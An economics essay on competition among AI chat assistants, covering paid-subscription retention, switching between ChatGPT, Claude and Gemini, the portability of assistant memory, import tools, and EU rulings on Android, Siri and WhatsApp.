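Most new subscribers left within a year. Most of the figures below come from Kitson (2026), *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*. The one-year figure for xAI and the higher one for Google come from a Chinese report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

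| Provider | Still paying after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Google | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest | 20–25% |

OpenAI loses almost a quarter of its new customers in the first month, but 82 percent of those still paying after six months are still paying after a year. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* found a similar rate in emailed receipts. Of people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4 percent were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, though the receipts may miss some cancellations.

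CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reported that PNC Bank described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier" because the average one lasts seven months. That average is compatible with the retention rates in the table, although "stickier" sounds like the opposite finding. At those rates, new OpenAI customers would pay for an average of about seven of their first twelve months.

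*Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Netflix and Spotify keep about 70 percent of new customers for a year, based on the same card data. Switching costs are only one possible reason for the gap. Someone who leaves Claude can find something similar at once, but Netflix has programmes that no rival carries. Some streaming customers may also stay only because their subscriptions renew automatically. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) found many more cancellations at ten subscription services in months when customers got a new payment card and had to renew actively. The free versions of chat assistants can't explain the gap by themselves, because Spotify has one too.

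Paying users also respond to new models. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better one, the share of customers who had paid only its rival and now pay the releasing company rises by about 25 percent that month and is still up 23 percent the next. These increases are relative, so if 4 in every 100 of the rival's customers normally started paying the other company in a month, 5 would do so after a release. Some of those 5 may also keep paying the rival, so Kitson's comparison of these users to people throwing out an old pair of shoes may overstate how readily they switch.

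Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. The release probably doesn't account for all of this growth. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that same month, and millions of users moved towards Claude in a protest called QuitGPT, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026). Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the school, noted that OpenAI's active users stayed about level while Anthropic's rose sharply. He and his co-authors had already found that every major release they tracked between May 2023 and December 2025 coincided with growth across the whole market. Such growth can hide switching, because newcomers replace the customers a company loses.

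Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price increase would cut demand from these customers by 46 percent. By the textbook rule for a firm selling one product, profit is highest when the gap between the price and the cost of serving another customer is 1 divided by 4.6, or 22 percent, of the price. On a $20 plan, that gap is about $4.35. The estimate depends on the researchers' model, and some of the customers who dropped the paid plan would move to the same company's free version rather than leave.

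### A taste for AI and a taste for one provider

Someone may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because she likes AI so much that each is worth its price. Or she may pay for both because each makes the other more useful, for example if she uses one to write code and the other to check it. The two companies compete for her money in the first case and help each other in the second. Egan and colleagues distinguish these cases with a model that builds on work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow.

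Suppose ChatGPT alone is worth *u* to a user and Claude alone is worth *v*. Having both is worth *u* + *v* + *g*, where *g* is positive if the services help each other and negative if they do the same job. If each is worth $25 a month on its own and costs $20, but both together are worth only $35, then *g* is −$15. A second subscription would add $10 of value for $20, so she buys only one. A heavier user who values each at $60, with the same *g*, gets $45 of value from the second and buys both. People can therefore pay for two assistants even when they are substitutes.

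The researchers could not estimate *g* from one month's purchases, so they followed the same people over time. Roughly, someone who pays for ChatGPT in some months and Claude in others, but seldom for both at once, has a lasting taste for AI and treats the two as substitutes. If she tends to start and stop both at the same time, they are probably worth more to her together than separately.

Research reported by 凤凰网 found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI and much less in which provider they prefer. The correlation between tastes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services is 0.89. If each taste were the sum of a general liking for AI and a separate liking for the provider, and liking for the provider varied equally for both companies, the general liking would account for 89 percent of the variation between people. The services have also become closer substitutes as their abilities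 have converged.

This is strong evidence against provider dependence among people who pay. It is less informative about technology dependence, because someone can value AI highly and still manage well without it.

### What a cancellation can mean

A customer who stops paying OpenAI by card may have moved to Claude, gone back to free ChatGPT, started using an account from her employer, or given up on AI. She may also be paying OpenAI through Apple's app store. Faisal warns that the card data may miss such purchases. The study leaves out free use and employers' accounts, so low retention cannot show how many people changed assistants.

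A work account is a realistic substitute for a personal plan. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that 78 percent of people whose employer gives them an AI tool also use it for personal tasks.

The larger omission is free use. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) compares the banks' figures with a Pew survey in which 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot and 24 percent used one daily. If about 3 percent pay, there are roughly eight daily users for every paying user. Paying users may be unusually quick to switch, because a monthly charge prompts them to ask whether the service is worth it. Free users don't get that prompt, and about a third of people in the Bing experiment never reconsidered their default search engine. People could keep using free ChatGPT out of habit for years, even while paid retention stayed low.

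EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports app-use data from the research firm Apptopia, which found that ChatGPT lost the smallest share of its users, 25 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude and Grok. These figures combine free and paying users, so they can't show whether free users are more loyal.

### Using several assistants but paying for one

Egan and colleagues found that paying users commonly pay for several assistants, but less commonly than before. Survey results seem to conflict with this. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82 percent of users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 53 percent at least three. They received 388 responses, but these percentages come from only 170 people. They also recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80 percent of the people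 who described their habits used AI every day. Enthusiasts like these are the most likely to try many assistants.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has better evidence on ordinary users. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent named different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice.

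In YipitData's receipts, under 6 percent of ChatGPT's paying customers at the end of 2025 were also paying for Claude. This is hard to reconcile with The Desk's *Bango survey* (2025), in which Americans reported paying for about four premium AI subscriptions each. Respondents may have counted any app with AI in it.

Distinguishing between trying, using and paying for an assistant resolves most of the conflict. If one assistant writes better code and another makes better pictures, an enthusiast has a reason to pay for both. Once each can do both jobs well, she can pay for one and use the other's free version. The decline in double payment is therefore compatible with easy switching.

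Paying for two assistants can also be a step in switching from one to the other. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, about two-thirds still paid for both, a quarter paid only for Claude, 5 percent paid only for ChatGPT, and fewer than 3 percent paid for neither. These people were more willing to drop one provider than to give up paid AI, but anyone with two subscriptions was presumably keen on AI to begin with.

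### Why ChatGPT still leads

ChatGPT has kept a large lead even though it is easy to leave, but the size of that lead depends on what is counted. The worldwide figures below are Sensor Tower's, reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. The sessions figure is an estimate by the firm Graphite, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The shares of main assistants are Zou's, and the last row is derived from the card data.

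| Measure, all in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users worldwide, end of May | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Main assistant of US users, June | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | Over 81% | – | – |
| Paying US consumers who pay for it, April | 83% | – | 17% |

ChatGPT's share of sessions is much higher than its share of users. One likely reason is that many people open Gemini or Claude occasionally but do most of their work in ChatGPT.

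Even when switching is easy, people have little reason to leave a product if the alternatives are no better, and the main chat assistants may be about equally good for everyday questions. Awan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in users' satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although their sample was too small to detect modest differences.

ChatGPT's lead is smaller where differences in quality are easier to see. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent, though only 7 percent of users overall had Claude as their main assistant. A programmer can see whether the code runs, so she may notice a better assistant sooner than someone asking for holiday ideas.

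Brand also matters, mostly because it affects which assistants people try. Almost everyone in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT, and 86 percent had used it in the past month, while 79 percent had heard of Claude and 34 percent had used it in the past month. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. ChatGPT had more trust among people who had never used it, with 54 percent ranking it in their top three. People also thought better of Bing after researchers paid them to try it, but Claude's users chose Claude themselves, and many may have trusted it beforehand.

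Some evidence suggests that habit keeps users from switching assistants. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit could explain that difference, but so could selection, if the people who tried ChatGPT first and disliked it had already left. In a Morning Consult survey, 29 percent said they were happy with the AI they already used, up 4.3 points. Their satisfaction is a reason to stay, but it is at least as consistent with preference as with inertia.

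Free access is probably the main reason ChatGPT keeps its lead, because most people never pay and so have no monthly bill to make them reconsider. They try ChatGPT first because they know the brand, and for ordinary tasks they seldom notice a large enough difference in quality to look elsewhere. No one has yet repeated the Bing experiment with a large group of free ChatGPT users, which would show how much of the lead comes from users preferring ChatGPT.

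Easy switching would not protect competition if one company's models became much better than the rest. Customers who switch easily would move to that company, and Egan and colleagues accept that a lead rivals could not match would give it market power. Their data end before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models. Providers can also make leaving harder, for instance by building assistants that remember more about each user.

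## An assistant's memory: whether personal data holds users

When a user tells a chat assistant her daughter's name, the provider's software can save a note and show it to the language model in later conversations. The model itself doesn't change. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes such a system as one that reads selected notes. These notes can make the assistant seem to know her, while a rival has to start from nothing. But notes are easy to copy, so it isn't obvious that they can hold a user for long.

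Providers keep four main kinds of record.

| Record | Example | How a user can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Last March's conversation about a mortgage | Download the transcripts |
| Notes about the user | "Vegetarian, two children, likes short answers" | Copy the text |
| Project files | A draft grant application and its budget | Save copies, if she has no originals |
| Connections to other accounts | Permission to read her email | Give the new assistant the same permission |

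### What users can take with them

Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), and Google and Meta also let them upload conversations from other services. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says a user's ZIP file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link then expires after 24 hours. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's Business or Enterprise account can't export anything themselves and have to ask whoever runs the account.

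The notes are easier to get than the transcripts. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells users to open the memory settings, or ask Claude to write out its memories of them word for word.

Transcripts are less useful than an assistant's memory. OpenAI tells university users that if they upload an old conversation to ChatGPT, it serves as reference material only in the conversation where they upload it. To use its contents in every conversation, an assistant has to turn them into notes or search them each time.

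European law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere, but lawmakers wrote it before chatbots existed. According to *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, the right covers data a person provided or a company observed about her, but not what the company's system inferred. On that reading, a user's statement that "I have two children" is portable, but the assistant's inference that she "tends to worry about money" may not be. In practice, she can get both by asking the assistant.

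The same law, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, also requires companies to send data directly to one another at a user's request, where technically feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that direct transfers between AI services are still rare. The initiative, a non-profit that builds tools for moving personal data, doubts that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse.

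### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

In a 2023 article on data-enabled learning, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two forms of data feedback. *Across-user learning* improves a product for everyone, and *within-user learning* improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. In the messaging example, across-user learning would raise the quality of the leading service, while within-user learning raises only that customer's switching cost, *s*. ChatGPT's notes on one user don't improve it for anyone else, so memory can't explain why newcomers choose ChatGPT over Claude.

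AI companies value data pooled across users. Google trains its models on people's conversations with Gemini, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on theirs. But business users often don't contribute data. Since 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained on what companies send through its programming interface, and such promises are common in business contracts. A bank's staff may therefore use an assistant all day without improving it for anyone else.

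It is harder to say how much an extra million users' chats improve a model. Companies also train on public text, work they pay experts to do, and problems whose answers a computer can check. Rivals can get all of these without many users. Google's search data had diminishing returns for Bing, and the same may be true of chat data.

### The argument that memory will hold users

Some researchers expect what a product learns about each user to matter more than older sources of lock-in. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) writes that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, and less from network size alone.

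In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) makes the boldest version of this claim, calling memory the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created. He compares leaving an assistant that has a memory to a "cognitive amputation". He also argues that an assistant's value grows faster than its memory, because it can combine what it remembers. For example, twenty notes form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more, and each additional note roughly doubles the number of groups.

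Brcic calls this "Network Effect 2.0", but it isn't a network effect in the usual sense, since nobody else has to join. The arithmetic also counts every combination of facts, useful or not. Knowing that a user is vegetarian and visiting Lisbon helps an assistant suggest a restaurant, but most pairs, such as her shoe size and her preferred spreadsheet format, aren't useful together. Brcic supports the claim with his own experience of preferring the assistant that knew him best, and says that researchers still need to measure how value grows with memory.

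Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that a person forgets most of what she told her assistant, while the assistant can search all of it. She may come to rely on it to recall her past decisions and promises, and feel less able to manage without it. If she can't take that record with her, leaving means losing details of her past that she no longer remembers. Dorri and Zwick predict that this will raise switching costs and help leading firms keep their customers, but that strong rights to move data would weaken both effects. They offer these predictions as propositions for others to test.

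Their argument combines dependence on a provider with dependence on the technology, and portability reduces only the first. If a user can move the record from ChatGPT to Claude, she no longer depends on OpenAI. But she may still need some assistant to tell her what she decided, and she would feel the loss if every assistant went offline.

Subscription records can't easily show whether memory keeps users. Fewer than half of new paying subscribers stay with an assistant for a year, but those who last six months are much more likely to continue. Memory would produce that pattern, since long-standing customers have more to lose, but so would the early departure of people who never liked the product much. Brcic suggests comparing how long users stay when an assistant has memory and when it doesn't. A provider could make that comparison fair by switching memory on for a random half of its new users.

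### What a short profile is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated the value of tailoring an assistant's answers to a user's tastes. They used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and choose between them. From these votes they estimated how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji, links and other features, and how much these preferences vary between people. Accuracy mattered most, but tastes in style varied a lot. Although the average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, 42 percent of users preferred one without.

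The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and predicted which answers they would choose. If one answer is worth *d* more to a user than another, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). She picks each of two equally good answers half the time, and an answer worth 1 more 73 percent of the time. The researchers compared each method's answers with the ordinary answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that suited the average user best.

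| Method | What it uses about the user | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among ten models' answers to suit the average user | Nothing | 54% |
| Choose among ten models' answers to suit this user | Her tastes | 65% |
| Give Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four written instructions | Her strongest tastes in style, as text | 68% |
| Choose among six models' answers, with and without instructions | Her tastes | 77% |

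The first method gains little because it serves Gemini's own answer to 61 percent of requests, and each of those counts as a tie. Adding the user's tastes raises the win rate to 65 percent and accounts for 69 percent of the total improvement in value, so knowing the user adds more value than knowing which model is best for each question.

In the third method, Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into a few plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables. One model with these instructions did about as well as a service that generated ten answers and knew exactly which one the user would like. The instructions didn't help other users, so the gain came from knowing the individual. This bears directly on lock-in because the instructions improved the answers of all six models the researchers tried them on, so a user could paste the same few lines into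 any of them.

The comparison depends partly on links, which account for 42 percent of the gain from instructions. The method credits links whether or not they work, and some of the added links may be broken. If links received no credit, written instructions would win 61 percent of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64 percent. A short profile would still provide most of the benefit.

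An assistant also has to learn a user's tastes before anyone can write them down. In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues had a service learn from a user's choices between pairs of answers. Ten choices closed 29 percent of the gap between knowing nothing about her tastes and knowing them fully, and forty closed 58 percent, so the service learned as much from the first ten as from the next thirty. These diminishing returns are the opposite of the accelerating value that Brcic predicts, and they mean a new assistant could catch up on style fairly quickly.

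The service in that simulation started with information about how tastes vary across the population, which is what across-user learning provides. But the researchers got this information from public Arena data, so a small company could get it too.

These results are predictions about simulated users, and no person voted on the answers written with instructions. The votes date from 2024 and 2025, when models were weaker, and most of them can't show whether someone who liked long answers still liked them a few days later. If tastes shift that quickly, remembering them is worth less than the study suggests.

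The study also covers only style, which is one part of what memory does. It doesn't measure how useful it is for an assistant to remember which drugs made a patient ill, or who died in chapter three of a user's novel. Users can move these facts to another assistant too, since they are text, but the facts take more than four lines and leaving one out could matter a lot. A short profile probably provides most of the benefit of memory for someone who asks unrelated everyday questions, but much less of it for someone with a long project.

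Memory could also keep people with an assistant that suits them less well than another would. For 53 percent of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the best one for the average user. Someone who stays with a popular assistant because it has stored information about her may never find out that another one writes the way she likes.

### The import tools of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and Google both made it easier for users to move their memory over from a rival assistant. Anthropic supplies a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them, including their instructions, personal details, projects and corrections. They then paste the reply into Claude. Anthropic advertises in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that this takes less than a minute.

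The company is more cautious on its help page, where it calls imports experimental and says that Claude may not always incorporate the memories. Claude's memory also focuses on work, so it may drop unrelated personal details. A programmer would lose little, but someone who had spent a year talking to ChatGPT about her divorce could lose most of what she wanted to transfer.

Google launched a similar tool on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026), and was still promoting it in November in *ICYMI* (2026). Gemini also accepts whole chat histories, so users can search and continue their old conversations. Each file can be up to 5 gigabytes and an import can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. As of April, Google didn't offer the tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland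 or the United Kingdom, even though European law gives people an explicit right to move their data.

Importing memory into a new assistant can reduce what a user loses by switching, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that memory adds $10 a month to the value of her current assistant, and that a new assistant learns half of whatever it is missing each month. If she switches without an import, she loses $10 in the first month, $5 in the second and so on, for a total of $20. If she imports 80 percent of that value, she loses $2, then $1 and so on, for a total of $4. A rival that is otherwise better by $1 a month would take 20 months to make up for the first loss, but only four for the second. Even without an import, the loss is temporary because the new assistant also learns.

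The import tools mainly help people who have already decided to leave. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls the process simple but adds that "you have to know where to look". Many Google users never reconsidered their search engine, and ChatGPT users who behave the same way won't see an import button in Claude's settings.

Challengers have the most reason to build import tools. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* reports that when Google launched its own, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini had 750 million monthly users. Companies all gain from easy imports but not from easy exports. The copying method relies on the old assistant to write out its own notes, and its provider could tell it to refuse or leave things out. The Data Transfer Initiative hopes companies will keep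 offering exports but isn't certain they will, and worries that they will go back to trapping people with their own data. Its *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format it has written for conversation histories, which would make imports more reliable if companies adopted it.

Privacy concerns can also discourage people from switching. Google may train its models on imported conversations, and a user who uploads her whole chat history hands over her health worries along with her recipes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, built a free tool called Selective Memory to deal with this. It runs on the user's own computer, where it reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, then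 saves the edited file for the new service.

Few people are likely to use Selective Memory in its current form, because they would have to install the programming language Python and go through their conversations one by one. Its makers call it a demonstration meant to prompt the large companies to act. As Tech and Social Cohesion points out, the tool's keywords may miss what is dangerous in a particular place, such as a mention of someone's religion or of a protest. A readable file of everything a person has told an AI is also a risk if it is stored on a phone that soldiers may search at a checkpoint.

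Connected accounts reduce the need to move an assistant's memory. MacRumors reported that in October 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT read iCloud email and calendars. A new assistant with that kind of access can find out where its user is travelling next week without notes from the old one. Google has an advantage because it already holds so much of this data. Its *Make the switch* explains that Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history with her permission.

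### Why a phone number is easier to move

Regulators have dealt with a portability problem before. Until 1993, an American business that changed phone companies lost its toll-free number, even if it had printed the number on its catalogues and vans. A federal rule then let businesses keep their numbers. In a 2007 study, Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI lowered their prices for toll-free service after the numbers became portable. This result wasn't clear in advance from economic theory, because switching costs can also lead companies to lower their introductory prices.

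Studies of mobile phones in Europe reached similar conclusions. Daegon Cho, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang examined 15 EU countries and found that prices fell after customers could keep their numbers when they switched carriers. Sean Lyons compared a wider group of countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching only where a transfer took no more than five days. ChatGPT's exports can take up to seven days, which looks slow by that standard, but the delay matters less because a user can start with Claude while she waits.

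An assistant's notes transfer less reliably than a phone number, which works the same way at every company and arrives either complete or not at all. The notes' usefulness depends on how the next model interprets them. "Likes blunt feedback" may produce useful criticism from one model and rudeness from another, and the user may not notice for weeks that a note is missing. Users also learn how to phrase requests and which kinds of answer to check. No export includes that knowledge, though much of it probably applies to other assistants.

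In other ways memory is easier to move than a phone number. Only one company can hold a number at a time, so the old company had to release it, and it took a law to make companies do that. A user can copy her notes without the provider's agreement and keep them in two assistants at once. The copies will start to differ as she tells one assistant things she doesn't tell the other, but she can try a new assistant for a month without giving up the old one.

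The phone studies are therefore an encouraging but imperfect guide. Letting customers keep their phone numbers lowered prices when the number was the main thing stopping them from switching carriers. Most people may stay with a chat assistant more out of habit and satisfaction than because of its saved notes. If so, making the notes easy to move will change little. The notes matter more when a whole company's staff build them up together.

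### Who owns the record

Copying a memory doesn't remove the original. This became a practical problem in October 2026, when Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy. A buyer might want its users' chats, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to their sale. In early December a buyer won the company's platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the result that the buyer would get users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

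Brcic had pointed to the earlier bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which raised fears that its customers' DNA data would be auctioned. People who sent in a saliva sample at least knew they were handing over something sensitive, whereas someone who chats with an AI companion every night for two years may not realize she is building up an asset that a company can sell.

The right to a copy helps her move to another service, but it doesn't let her choose who holds the original. For that, she needs the company to delete the original, and she has to ask before the sale goes through.

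## Assistants built into phones, apps and office software

Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all built assistants into products that people already use. Many people may keep a built-in assistant without thinking about it, as some people in the Bing experiment kept their default search engine. Even a user who has copied her notes into a new assistant may find that the button on the side of her phone still opens the old one. A built-in assistant may also have an advantage that no search engine had, because the company that controls a phone's operating system decides what each assistant on it can do.

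### Why acting in other apps matters

Being the default gives a search engine the searches of people who never choose one, but it doesn't make other search engines worse. Anyone can use the full version of Bing by typing its address into a browser.

An *agent*, an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, needs more access to the phone. To order a user's usual dinner, for example, it has to open the delivery app, find the dish and fill in her address, perhaps while she is doing something else. On Android, Google's Gemini can do this in a separate virtual window, using a feature that Google has so far reserved for its own services. A rival assistant can suggest a dish, but the user has to order it herself.

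Suppose a phone's built-in assistant is worth 10 to a user, and a rival with the same access to her apps would be worth 14, of which 6 comes from acting in those apps. Without that access, the rival is worth 8. She will keep the built-in assistant even if she compares the two carefully and switching takes no money or effort, so a choice screen wouldn't change her choice. She would also truthfully tell a researcher that she preferred the built-in assistant.

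The built-in assistants differ in how much they control.

| Assistant | How users open it | What it can read | Where it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on iPhones | Side button, "Hey Siri" or a swipe | Messages, email, photos, the screen | Across apps |
| Gemini on Android | Home button or "Hey Google" | The screen, sensors, data stored by apps | Across apps |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Search bar | Mainly what users send it | Within WhatsApp |
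| Copilot and Gemini in office software | Buttons in documents and email | Work files and email | Mainly within the office programs |

### Google's model inside Siri

The new Siri depends on a competitor's technology. In a joint statement on 12 January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's next AI models on Gemini (Google, 2026). The deal is reportedly not exclusive, and TechBriefly (2026) cites estimates that Apple will pay around $1 billion. Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

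Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June and promised users a beta version later in the year. Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and edit and share a set of photos.

In the search deal, Google pays Apple, and iPhone users see Google's name and advertisements. In the Siri deal, Apple pays Google and keeps the direct relationship with users. Apple says that nobody can access the personal data its servers handle for Siri, so Google should gain little data feedback from the deal. If Apple later replaced Gemini with Claude, people would press the same button and might not notice. The default therefore strengthens users' dependence on Apple much more than their dependence on Google.

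Siri's app opens with Siri but lets people switch to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). This makes ChatGPT's answers easy to reach but doesn't give ChatGPT Siri's control over other apps.

### Limits on Google's deals for Gemini

In April 2025, before Judge Mehta decided on remedies in the search case, a Google executive testified that the company had been paying Samsung since January to install the Gemini app on its phones. Under Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts, Google can still pay Samsung to install Gemini, but it can't require Samsung to keep Perplexity's assistant off the same phone.

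The ban covers distribution of the Gemini app, so it doesn't obviously apply to a contract to supply a model for Siri. It also doesn't guarantee that a rival assistant on Android can do everything Gemini can, a problem the European Union has begun to address.

### What Europe requires of Android and iPhones

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of Android to rival assistants, free of charge. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of these features had been almost exclusive to Gemini. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

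Users will be able to open a rival assistant by holding down the home button or saying its wake word, even when the screen is off. With their consent, the assistant will be able to read the screen, use data that other apps store on the phone, and carry out tasks in those apps. Google must also let rivals run AI models on the phone and work in the background on the same terms as its own services. Google may not require a rival to be the default assistant for any of this.

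Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that someone could call one for directions and another for work. A companion decision makes AI chatbots with search functions eligible for Google's search data from January 2027. Both decisions are binding, although the process that produced them cannot lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

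Google may limit five of the most sensitive features, including operating other apps through the screen, to assistants that pass a certification. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this returns to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. The rules constrain Google by involving independent certifiers, requiring objective conditions and limiting each assessment to four weeks, but Google still has an obvious conflict of interest in judging whether its competitors are safe.

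Phone makers can still choose the default assistant and sell that position. In the example above, the order would raise the rival's value from 8 back to 14 for a user who looks for it, but would do little to reach someone who never thinks about which assistant she uses.

Google has challenged both decisions in court, Sood (2026) reported on 29 September in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. It argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google's privacy objections are about the search data.

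Apple responded to the same law by withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says regulators would make the company give any assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to send messages and make purchases. Apple had proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let rivals use the same features as Siri. It would have launched Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months.

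The Commission says that Apple asked for a blanket exemption, which the law doesn't allow, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision not to launch Siri AI in Europe was "Apple's and Apple's only", PYMNTS reported.

Apple's security concern is reasonable. An assistant that reads email may encounter instructions an attacker has hidden there, and it can cause more damage if it is allowed to do more. But Siri poses this risk too, and Apple's plan would have given Siri up to 18 months to win users before rivals had equal access. Certification, which the Commission accepted for Android a month later, is a fairer way to manage the risk.

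### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp dispute is about a default assistant in an app that people already open to talk to their friends. In March 2025 Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp's search bar. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation that July, warning that people could become "locked in" because Meta AI's answers seemed to improve as it gathered information about them. That concern looks weaker now that people can move much of their profile to another assistant by copying a few lines of text.

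Meta then banned other general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, under terms it introduced on 15 October 2025 that took effect on 15 January 2026. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025). Engadget's *ChatGPT in WhatsApp will stop working in January* explained that they had to link a ChatGPT account before the ban took effect to keep their conversations, because WhatsApp offered no way to export them.

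Regulators acted unusually fast. On 24 December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while its investigation continued (*Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case that month. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On 9 June, it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Italy had closed its case the day before because the Commission's investigation now covered the country (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

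The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, justified it by the history of earlier platforms. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), she warned that without the order the market could have tipped before the investigation was over.

Meta said it would appeal. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Meta had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, but the Commission rejected this in its full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

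Meta's argument is plausible for ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI announced it was leaving WhatsApp, and which kept growing afterwards. It is less convincing for small assistants such as Luzia and Poke. Few people would look for these assistants by name, so the assistants benefit more from being in an app people already open every day.

### Copilot and Gemini in office software

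At work, the employer usually chooses the default. In January 2025 Google included Gemini in its business office plans. On the Business Standard plan, the monthly price per employee fell from $32 to $14 for firms that had been buying Gemini as an extra, and rose from $12 to $14 for firms that had not. Once a firm has paid for Gemini, a rival that costs $20 a month has to be worth $20 more than Gemini, even if the firm would have chosen the rival at equal prices.

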